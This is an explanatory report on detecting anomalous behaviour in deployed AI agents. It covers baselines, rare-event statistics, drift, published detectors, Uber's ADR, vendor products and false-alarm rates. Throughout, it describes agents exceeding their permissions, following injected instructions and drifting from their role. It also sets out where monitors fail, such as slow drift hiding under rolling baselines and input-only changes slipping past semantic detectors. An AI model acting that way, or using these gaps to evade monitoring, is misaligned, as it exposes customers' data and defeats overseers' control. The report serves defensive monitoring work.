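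Even a correct description does not settle every case. Dana could request a review to copy the customer data before joining a competitor. The run would be normal for a review, so the company would have to check whether Dana usually requests reviews and where the report went. The anomalous letter could also have an innocent cause. The assistant might have opened the other accounts to suggest a competitive price, though doing so may still break a confidentiality rule.

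### How many runs are enough

A company that has never seen the assistant open a second account might conclude that it never will. The number of past runs limits how much confidence that conclusion deserves. If an action occurs in a share `p` of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 300 independent runs is `(1 - p)^300`. The 95% upper bound is the value of `p` that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
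p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

If an agent never takes an action in 300 runs, its true rate of taking that action could still be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Comparable runs without the action | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 1%, the assistant would take the action about ten times in its next 1,000 letters. The first occurrence is therefore a reason to look at the run but weak evidence of an attack.

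Novelty checks can also flag legitimate actions when there are many kinds that each occur rarely. Suppose there are 50, and each occurs independently in 0.1% of runs. If the baseline is built from the first 300 runs, each kind has a 74% chance of being absent from it. Nearly 4% of later runs would then contain a legitimate action missing from the baseline.

The calculation for 300 runs depends on several assumptions:

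- The runs have the same task, agent version and permissions, and similar users.
- One run does not affect another. Ten retries of the same letter are not ten independent runs.
- The rate stays constant.
- The log would contain the action if it happened. With 5% sampling, 300 runs leave only about 15 traces, and the bound rises from 1% to 18%.

Bhardwaj's statistics also assume independent runs from an unchanging agent. Bhardwaj warns that this assumption can fail if a provider reuses stored answers to identical requests or updates the model during a test. Attacks break it more seriously, because an attacker chooses when to act. Three hundred letters to honest customers are little evidence of how the assistant would respond to an email with a hidden instruction.

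The company may have to restart its count of baseline runs when the agent gets a new tool, because the agent can now do things it couldn't do before. If the agent had no access to a file-sharing service, 300 runs without an upload are no evidence of what it will do with access. A new model or prompt can also change how the agent uses its existing tools. The company may not know that the model has changed, because providers can update models without notice.

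*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that, after a new model release, the company suspend the agent, discard the baseline, build a new one and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation. The proposed monitor compares the text of the agent's reasoning, which can change a great deal between models. Tool calls may change less, so suspension could be excessive for an assistant that needs approval for every letter, though it is more sensible for an agent that makes payments without approval.

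A less disruptive option is to measure how much the update changed. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving the old and new versions the same requests and calculating how often they choose different outcomes, such as answering, passing the request to a person or authorising an action:

```
D = P[outcome of old version ≠ outcome of new version]
```

If the versions choose different outcomes for six of 200 stored requests, `D` is 3%, and engineers can inspect those six. *RADE* cautions that a difference may be an improvement, and that the measure misses changes within the same type of outcome. If both versions send the letter but the new one adds an unauthorised discount, `D` does not count the difference. Agents also vary by chance, so the company should first compare two runs of the old version. If they already differ by 2%, a result of 3% is weak evidence that the new version behaves differently.

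The company can reuse the old version's traces for some of these comparisons, but it has to run the new version to get its traces. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario with a fixed number of tests. Detecting changes in rare actions, such as opening other customers' accounts, could take many more.

### Slow drift and bad habits

Some systems continually update the baseline to keep up with legitimate changes, but this can hide a slow fault or a patient attacker. Suppose the assistant normally reads ten emails per letter, with a standard deviation of three, and the number then rises by 10% a week. If the software recalculates the baseline each week, the first increase has a z-score of only 0.33. Later increases look just as small if the spread grows with the average. After a year, the assistant would be reading about 1,400 emails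 per letter.

If the company also kept the original baseline, the z-score against it would pass 3 in the seventh week. The company would still have to replace that baseline after a legitimate change, but it could require a person to approve the replacement and record the reason.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this weakness in methods used by the security tools Wazuh and OpenSearch. They detect sudden changes well, but may become less sensitive to unusual behaviour that persists. The paper notes that such behaviour can still be implausible for a person, for example because its timing is too regular. Regular timing would not help to identify anomalous behaviour in agents, because they often work at regular times for good reasons.

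A method called CUSUM is better at detecting small, lasting changes. It keeps a running total of departures from a fixed baseline:

```
total = max(0, previous total + z - k)
```

CUSUM subtracts an allowance, `k`, from each run's z-score before adding it to a running total, which stops ordinary variation from building up. If `k` is 0.5 and every run has a z-score of 1, the total reaches 5 after ten runs, although no single run would look unusual. Bhardwaj suggests building on CUSUM to monitor deployed agents, but leaves this for future work.

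There is little evidence about how quickly real workplace agents drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulated 847 workflows and found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, with faster decline later. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and deployed agents may behave differently. If a real assistant drifted after 73 letters, the company could never collect 300 comparable runs.

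A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Suppose a badly designed search tool had always made the assistant open 41 accounts to find one customer. After 300 letters, opening 41 accounts would count as normal, and the first run after someone fixed the tool would look anomalous. TraceAegis's instruction to keep common conditions and remove outliers would make the baseline worse if most of the examples were bad.

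An agent's history shows what it usually does, which may differ from what the company would allow. Many companies may have this problem. In Salt Security's survey, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action in the previous year. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* quotes Patricia Titus, a security chief at Abnormal AI, who says companies are having to "go back in time" because they deployed agents before they had controls. Companies should therefore compare a sample of an agent's past runs with its declared purpose before using those runs as a baseline.

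### How security teams rate their own baselines

Abnormal AI's 2026 *State of Behavioral Security Report* surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. The company sells behavioural monitoring and launched a set of AI security products in September 2026, two months before the report, according to ITPro's *Abnormal AI taps new CMO in fresh growth drive*. Abnormal AI therefore benefits if readers conclude they need better baselines.

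Abnormal AI's announcement, in NewsBreak's *New Research from Abnormal AI Finds Nearly Half of Security Teams Say*, states that 46% of respondents are "not at all effective at establishing what normal behavior looks like for AI agents". Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, makes the stronger claim that these respondents are unable to establish safe baselines. A team could have a rough baseline and still consider it ineffective.

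About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security. Only about one in seven gave a rating between the extremes. Respondents may have been rating different things, since a list of permitted tools is much easier to maintain than a statistical model of each task.

Other answers are also hard to reconcile. While 76.2% of respondents said their organisations keep baselines for user sign-ins, only about half said they keep them for AI agents. Yet about 72% considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Non-human identities include service accounts that run the same backup every night, which may explain some of this confidence. IT Brew also reports that 87% of teams said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation, but that figure covers users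 and systems in general.

If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 46% would be about four percentage points. Self-rating adds greater uncertainty, because a team with a poor baseline may not know how much it misses.

The survey is better evidence of what security teams plan to buy. AI agents were the top choice for investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, chosen by 43% of respondents, compared with 14% for connections between applications. Titus advises companies to start by listing all their agents and giving each one an owner, who should describe its normal behaviour and help set its limits.

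## How well anomaly detectors perform in published tests

Researchers have built detectors that automatically compare new runs with normal behaviour, but the field is young. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agents' logs and classed only nine as anomaly detection. Detectors differ widely in method. For example, TraceAegis derives rules from tool calls, TrajAD uses a small language model to find the faulty step in a run, and Trajectory Guard quickly checks whether a list of steps suits the task. All three score well, but mostly on runs that researchers had deliberately made abnormal.

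### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a company tests a detector on 200 runs, of which 20 are abnormal. The detector flags 25 runs, and 15 of those are abnormal.

- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are abnormal: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of abnormal runs that the detector flags: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It weights them equally, although a company may care far more about a missed theft than a false alarm. Precision falls when anomalies become rarer, even if the detector stays the same (explained in the next section).

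Some studies instead report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal run higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### TraceAegis

TraceAegis comes from the National University of Singapore and the financial technology company Ant Group. It uses the order, inputs and results of tool calls, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

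TraceAegis first sorts an agent's tools into levels by the order in which past runs used them. One of the two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. Its first level is a tool that lists symptom keywords, its second is a tool that recommends departments, and its third contains the departments' own tools. TraceAegis then splits each run into short units that follow these levels. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, so the run for that patient produces one unit for each department. Finally, a language model turns the units into rules, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

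TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit that never appeared in the past runs. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the run meets the conditions in the rules.

The second test agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The researchers collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. For half of the abnormal runs, they used unsuitable requests or malicious tool responses to cause new sequences of tool calls, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The published scores are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent.

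For comparison, the researchers asked five language models to find the anomalies without TraceAegis. The table gives F1 for each model alone and as part of TraceAegis.

| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
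| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

(The introduction to *TraceAegis* gives the best scores for the two agents the wrong way round.)

TraceAegis improved every model's results, and splitting the runs into units helped most. Without that step, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score in the clinic test fell from 0.965 to 0.756. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis found all 150 new sequences with every model. Of the 150 familiar sequences that broke the logic, it missed 20 with the best models and 86 with Gemma.

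The clinic is a favourable case because the same symptoms should always lead to the same department. Dana's assistant opens a different customer's account for each letter, so a useful rule would have to check that the account and the contract belong to the same customer. The published prompt for checking conditions is also lenient, because it requires only one pair of similar items for a match and allows extra items. A mail search that returned a second customer's messages might therefore pass.

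The researchers also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. In a controlled environment, the company's staff altered the agent's sequence of actions, for example by making it write its report before it had finished testing. TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 altered sequences. *TraceAegis* reports this as 94.3% accuracy, but the figure is recall, and the paper does not give the number of false alarms.

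### TrajAD

Most of the anomalies in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are mistakes rather than attacks. The detector reads the task and then, for each step, the agent's stated reasoning, its action and the result. It decides whether the run is normal and, if not, identifies the first faulty step. The agent could then retry from just before the error instead of restarting the whole task. This would let Dana's assistant redo a draft, but not take back a letter it had sent.

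The training data, called TrajBench, comes from correct runs in five areas: reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical environments. The researchers made each anomaly in three steps:

1. They chose a step in a correct run, usually near the middle, and changed it.
2. A language model wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had continued after the change.
3. The software labelled the changed step as the error.

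Some changes to the runs introduced bad reasoning or a wrong tool input. Others added pointless steps, or made the agent continue after the task had finished or become impossible. The researchers paired each of the 31,742 altered runs with its original, giving 63,484 runs. People who reviewed 500 of them agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and kept 10% of the runs from each task for testing. They compared the fine-tuned model with four small models that had received no special training.

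| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for abnormal runs with the F1 for normal runs. The last column counts a model's answer only if it gives the correct step number and its description of the error resembles the correct one. The researchers added the second condition because models often guessed the step number without identifying the error.

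Fine-tuning clearly helped the model locate errors, although it still failed almost half the time. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, did no better after the same training, with a macro-F1 of only 79.0%. More training data did not always help, since a version of TrajAD trained on 50,000 runs scored 85.3%, better than the version trained on the full set.

Pairing the runs could have made the test easier. The description of the split does not mention keeping each altered run with its original, so TrajAD may have been trained on the correct version of a run and then tested on the version with an error. The comparison also covers only small models, and larger ones might locate errors better without special training.

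### Trajectory Guard

A detector that runs before every action has to be fast. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small neural network that takes the user's task and a list of steps, which can be plain instructions or tool calls. The network does not need the tools' results.

The software first converts the task and each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One part of the network condenses the task into 128 numbers. Another part reads the steps in order and condenses them into 128 numbers too, then tries to reconstruct the original steps from that summary. Training reduces a combined error, or loss:

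```
loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss
```

The contrastive loss is low when a task's numbers are close to those of its own steps and far from those of other tasks' steps. The reconstruction loss is low when the network can rebuild the sequence accurately. The network should therefore give a poor score to steps that do not fit the task and to steps in an unusual order. On a validation set, F1 was 0.92 with both losses, 0.82 with only the contrastive loss and 0.75 with only the reconstruction loss.

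Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal lists of steps from two public datasets, Galileo and AgentAlign. To make anomalies, Advani asked GPT-5 to insert one to three plausible but wrong steps into other lists from the same datasets. In one example, a telephone customer wanted to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a business line. GPT-5 added steps to search for new apps and check for maintenance on phone towers.

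The main test had 1,000 normal lists and 836 that GPT-5 had altered. Advani compared Trajectory Guard with four language models acting as judges.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
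| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on the Galileo lists and 0.94 on the AgentAlign ones. It was at least 17 times faster than the judges, and took 161 milliseconds on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Gemini was more accurate, however, and missed only 2% of the anomalies, while Trajectory Guard missed 9%. For an assistant that waits four minutes for Dana's approval, missing fewer anomalies is worth an extra half-second. Speed matters more for agents that make thousands of calls an hour.

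Trajectory Guard also found 86% of 3,802 attacks in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs in Who&When. Advani used no normal runs from either source, so these figures measure only recall, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. RAS-Eval consists of attacks that researchers designed, although Advani describes both sources as real-world failures.

The network made more errors on long runs because it has to fit any number of steps into the same 128 numbers. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

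### Why the three scores cannot be ranked

TraceAegis's best F1 of 0.965 can't be compared directly with TrajAD's 0.818, because the detectors looked for different anomalies in different agents' runs and TrajAD's figure is a macro-F1.

A detector's score can vary greatly from one test to another. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, a filter for attacks on agents, had an F1 of 0.77 on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections. Its F1 was 0.18 on the researchers' own benchmark, which covers 17 kinds of attack.

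Labels can affect scores even more. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines detectors that look for intrusions in records of computer activity. The same alarms from one detector, MAGIC, had a precision of 0.944 under one set of labels and below 0.001 under another. Comparisons are therefore most useful within a single test that uses the same runs and labels for every method.

### What each detector needs from the log

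A company can use a detector only if its logs contain the right data.

| Detector | User's request | Tool inputs | Tool results | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| TrajAD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trajectory Guard | Yes | If part of the step | No | No |

None of these detectors could work properly with OpenTelemetry's default spans, which leave out the text. TrajAD needs the most information, and even the standard Claude Cowork transcripts would not be enough because they omit the model's reasoning.

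*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detection with and without the text of tool calls on RAS-Eval. A detector using only tool names and response sizes, which would let a company avoid recording text, had an AUROC of 0.64. The same type of detector reached 0.92 with the text of the inputs and responses. The attacks mostly changed what the calls contained rather than which tools the agent used.

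Even with text, Zavrak's detector found only 21 of 57 attacks (37%) that changed just an input, compared with 87% of those that changed both the inputs and the responses. Opening contract C-2091 instead of C-2087 changes just an input, and software that compares general meaning can barely distinguish the two numbers. An exact check against the contract number in Dana's request would easily find the error.

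Records of intermediate steps can also reduce false alarms. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon employees, compares ways to evaluate two data-analysis agents. On 72 test cases, a method that used a language model to judge the trace reached an F1 of 0.90. A method that judged only text found as many of the known problems but raised five times as many false alarms. The two methods differed in other ways, so the missing trace may not account for the whole gap.

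### New tasks, changed tools and new models

Offices change their agents often, so a detector must work on runs that differ from its training data. The tests of the three detectors did little to measure whether they can.

| Detector | New tasks | Changed tools | New version of the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | New requests to the same two agents | Not tested | Not tested |
| TrajAD | One area left out of training | Only as part of that area | Not tested |
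| Trajectory Guard | Two outside sources, without normal runs | Only in those sources | Not tested separately |

TrajAD had the best test of new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a version without tasks from simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of the version trained on all five areas, but it located the faulty step in only 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the other version. They had made the anomalies in the new area by the same method, so the test showed that TrajAD could handle unfamiliar tasks, but not whether it could handle unfamiliar kinds of error.

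If runs of the same task appear in both the training and test data, a detector can learn which tools belong to the task without learning to recognise attacks. The overlap can therefore hide poor performance on new tasks. Zavrak measured this effect by splitting RAS-Eval in two ways.

| Data used | AUROC with shared tasks | AUROC with new tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and sizes | 0.898 | 0.640 |
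| Text of inputs and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A company that trained a detector on renewal letters should therefore expect it to score lower on quarterly reviews. A changed tool could cause particular trouble for TraceAegis, which treats any unfamiliar unit as abnormal. If the company replaced its contract store, TraceAegis would probably flag every letter until someone gave it normal runs that used the new store.

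Naagarajan and Streif (2026) provide evidence on new models in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a study of customer-service agents that failed without an error message. One of their detectors measures how far a run's text is from the text of successful runs, starting with the same text-conversion model as Trajectory Guard. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to guessing. A different detector, which reads the agent's internal activity, kept its accuracy. But it also needed new normal runs for each agent, and companies usually can't read the internals of a model they rent.

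### Altered runs and real failures

By altering correct runs, researchers know exactly which runs are abnormal and can test for attacks that no company has yet recorded. A detector that misses obvious alterations is unlikely to do well in an office. A good result is harder to interpret, because the alterations may leave clues that real failures lack.

Run length is one such clue. The anomalies GPT-5 made are usually longer than the original runs because it added steps to create them. Two of TrajBench's three anomaly types also tend to lengthen a run. In the clinic data for *TraceAegis*, normal runs averaged 4.7 tool calls, runs with new sequences 3.4, and runs with broken logic 6.6. A detector could do fairly well on any of these sets by finding runs of unusual length. None of the three papers reports how well a simple length rule would perform.

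In their own tests, Naagarajan and Streif found that counting steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, better than the 0.551 of the detector that compared text. The step count was still unreliable, since failed runs tended to be longer in airline tasks but slightly shorter in retail ones.

A similar problem affects tests in which detectors must find the faulty step. TrajBench always has one because the researchers put it there. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tests, only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which success was no longer possible. In most of the others, the agent gave up early. The labels then marked the point where it stopped as the error, so always choosing the last step was correct in 67% to 96% of cases in some tests. If Dana's assistant failed to mention an expiring discount, there might be no single wrong step for TrajAD to find.

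Real anomalies can also look very much like normal runs. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) reports that the failures its two best methods missed closely resembled normal behaviour. By contrast, GPT-5 was told to create anomalies by adding steps that did not fit. Advani acknowledges that relying on GPT-5 for the anomalies risks circular results. Advani also used these anomalies to choose the score above which Trajectory Guard raises an alert, so that threshold may be wrong for a real office.

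The normal runs in a test may also be artificial. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) found AgentDojo's runs of three to five calls too short for modelling behaviour. The researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls and assigned them to 12 invented users, each with a preferred mix of tasks. Their detector starts scoring only at the 20th event, so a task as short as a single renewal letter would finish before scoring began. Real employees have deadlines, holidays and odd requests, which a random mixture of tasks is unlikely to reproduce.

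*OpenClawBench* (2026) comes closer to real conditions because its anomalies arose during actual runs. They include ignored errors and unsafe changes to outside systems, sometimes in runs that still completed the task. A fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.729 on 2,646 runs. The labels marked 14.8% of the runs as abnormal, but models without special training flagged 42% to 50%. On TrajBench, where half of the runs are abnormal, such models instead missed many anomalies. The tests used different models and anomalies, but the contrast is a good reason for a company to check a detector's alert rate on its own runs before relying on it.

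### A test on Uber's production traffic

The ride-hailing company Uber has published results from ADR, a detector that monitors its employees' use of agents. When Li and colleagues described ADR, it had been running for more than ten months and covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 sessions a day. The sessions came from coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, so the results may not carry over to office agents.

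ADR collects prompts, stated reasoning, tool calls and details of the software the agent can use. One language model screens every session and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which can read a tool's source code and look up company policies and known attacks.

Uber first tested ADR on a benchmark of 302 tasks, which its engineers built from company experience, earlier benchmarks and tasks written by GPT-4. ADR found 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. In production, analysts sorted its alerts as follows:

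| Analysts' label | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Real problem, most often an exposed password or key | 34% |
| Correct detection of harmless activity, mainly Uber's own security tests | 17% |
| False alarm | 49% |

Precision was therefore 34%, or 51% if the security tests count as correct detections, compared with 100% on the benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to complex sessions, such as analysing large programs with many files. They argue that many of these alarms were cautious referrals rather than errors as the benchmark defines them, though an analyst still had to read each one.

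The two results are compatible. By the rule of three from the previous section, no false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. At 10,000 sessions a day, a rate that high would produce more than 100 false alarms daily. A benchmark with a few hundred normal runs is too small to rule out a large number of false alarms in production.

Uber does not report recall in production. Measuring it would require analysts to check a sample of the sessions that caused no alert. The 97.2% precision in the paper's abstract is for a separate filter that searches prompts for passwords and keys.

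On the benchmark, ADR detected all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused an agent's permissions. Five cases are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, though permission abuse is the category closest to a renewal assistant opening 40 other customers' accounts.

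## Deployed detection and the problem of false alarms

Few companies can build their own detector, as Uber did, but several vendors now sell detectors for agents. Their customers face the same problem Uber had in production. When harmful runs are rare, most alerts can be false even if the detector flags only a small fraction of normal runs.

### Google's three layers

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google unveiled Agent Anomaly Detection in April 2026 to work alongside an older service that looks for conventional signs of a break-in, such as connections to known malicious addresses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that the new service was in private preview. It probably still was on 23 November, since Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no wider release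 up to that date. Customers have to request access through a form.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis, which use an agent's OpenTelemetry logs and traces:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all sessions and flag the unusual ones.
2. A language model examines the flagged sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains its verdict.
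3. A closer analysis goes through the individual tool calls in the session, including their inputs.

The first layer keeps costs down, because the language model reads only the sessions that it flags.

Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool, starting 100 items further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. A catalogue of 5,000 items would take 50 calls. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual.

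The first layer could flag this session for its number of calls, and the starting points would show that the agent had copied everything, but not why. A warehouse manager checking stock and a competitor copying the product list could make the same 50 calls. The language model might find the reason in the conversation, so the service needs the text as well as the tool calls.

Google therefore requires customers to record prompts and answers, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. Since May, these logs have also included the user's ID, so an analyst can see who made the request. The agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of its Agent Development Kit for Python, with tracing turned on. The logs and traces must be in the same US storage region, which rules out companies that must keep them in Europe.

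Agents that don't meet these requirements do not appear in the service's list, and the service does not analyse the listed agents until the customer enables analysis. A security team could easily mistake a short list with no alerts for evidence that all its agents are behaving well.

The service looks for five kinds of threat. The first four come from OWASP's list of the top risks for agents. The office examples are invented.

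| Threat | What Google looks for | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Dangerous combinations of tools, manipulated inputs, hidden instructions | An email makes the assistant forward other messages |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Actions beyond the authority of the agent or its user | The assistant opens a contract that Dana has no right to see |
| Cascading failures | Spreading errors, endless loops, repeated retries | Two agents keep sending each other the same draft |
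| Rogue agents | Departures from the assigned role or instructions | The assistant starts negotiating prices |
| Resource exhaustion | Runaway use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth | The assistant rereads a whole mailbox for every letter |

Each finding includes a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions, according to Pogorelec. It also has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. A true anomaly can be harmless, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of an attack. A company could test the scores by checking whether its analysts confirm an anomaly in about 90% of findings scored 0.9.

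Google is also working on letting customers write their own detectors, which combine plain language with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. The inventory company could then define how much of the catalogue one user may normally retrieve. Testing the detector on past traffic would give the company a good estimate of how many alerts to expect. The company couldn't estimate well how many attacks the detector would miss unless it already knew which past sessions were attacks.

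### Products from Exabeam, Microsoft and Boomi

Exabeam's Agent Behavior Analytics extends the company's monitoring of employees to agents and now covers agents built with Google's tools. Exabeam includes it in its security platform at no extra cost. Some of its detections are fixed rules, such as an alert when a prompt contains a private key. Exabeam also lists detections that depend on past behaviour, including an agent's first use of a tool and an unusual rise in blocked prompts. Another detection compares the agent's model with the approved version, which would help detect the unannounced model changes that can make a baseline unreliable.

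Microsoft's closest equivalent is Entra ID Protection, which builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity. Microsoft lists six detections:

- access to resources the agent does not usually use
- more sign-ins than usual
- failed attempts to reach resources the agent has no permission for
- sign-ins on behalf of a user whose account Microsoft considers risky
- activity that matches known attack patterns
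- an administrator's own finding that someone has compromised the agent

Only the first two descriptions mention the agent's usual behaviour. The detections also rely mainly on sign-ins and access to resources, whereas Google's service reads the conversation and the inputs to tools. If Dana's assistant signed in to the customer database as usual and then opened 40 other customers' accounts, Entra might detect nothing unusual.

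Purview, which holds Microsoft's audit log, has a separate system for insider risk. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* announced a policy that applies automatically to agents made in Copilot Studio, presumably including Dana's. But Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, a training unit, tells administrators to add each "agent instance" to a policy by hand, and warns that an agent left out generates no risk signal even if it leaks data. The two pages seem to be about different kinds of agent, so an administrator should check which agents each policy covers.

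The length of the baseline period also affects how many alerts a product raises. *Detecting anomalies*, from the business integration software company Boomi, describes a normal range for each agent based on its last 30 days of activity. This range adapts quickly when an agent's work changes, but an agent that reviews every customer's account once a quarter could look anomalous every time, because its previous review is too old to be included.

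### Nine true alerts among a thousand

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector finds 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is true.

Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. This detector classifies 99% of runs correctly, but one that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.99% of them.

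The general formula for the share of alerts that are true, which the previous section called precision, is:

```
precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 - p) × f)
```

Here `p` is the share of runs that are harmful, `d` is the share of harmful runs that the detector flags, and `f` is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags. In the example, `p` is 0.0001, `d` is 0.9 and `f` is 0.01:

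```
0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.009
```

On a benchmark where half the runs are harmful, `p` is 0.5 and the same detector's precision is 98.9%. Several of the research detectors in the previous section had test sets with about this balance.

Improving the detection rate so that the detector finds all 10 harmful runs would raise the share of true alerts only from 0.9% to 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes far more difference, as the table shows. The last column assumes that checking an alert by hand takes 30 minutes, which is typical according to Google's figures in TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans*.

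| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 55 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 90% | 5 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would need 63 people working eight-hour days to check alerts. At 0.01%, roughly half the alerts are true and two people could check them all. In general, about half the alerts are true when the false-alarm rate equals the share of runs that are both harmful and detected, which is 0.009% here.

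By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. The share of harmful runs is even harder to measure, and the figure of 10 in this example is an assumption. If there were 100 harmful runs, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 8%.

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. If a detector checked each of them once a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise 5,000 false alarms a day across those organisations.

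### Cutting false alarms

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms, which is the main attraction of Google's layered design. Suppose the statistical layer is the 1% detector above and passes its 1,009 flagged runs to a language model. If the model recognises 90% of the harmful runs and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. The company misses about one more harmful run a day, but checking alerts takes 9 hours instead of 505.

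These rates are invented, and Google's overview gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The calculation also assumes that the two layers make unrelated mistakes. The statistical layer might flag a quarterly review because the agent opens 41 accounts, and the language model might wrongly confirm the alarm for the same reason. If the layers often share mistakes like this, the second will clear far fewer than 99% of the false alarms. It also can't catch a harmful run that the first layer missed.

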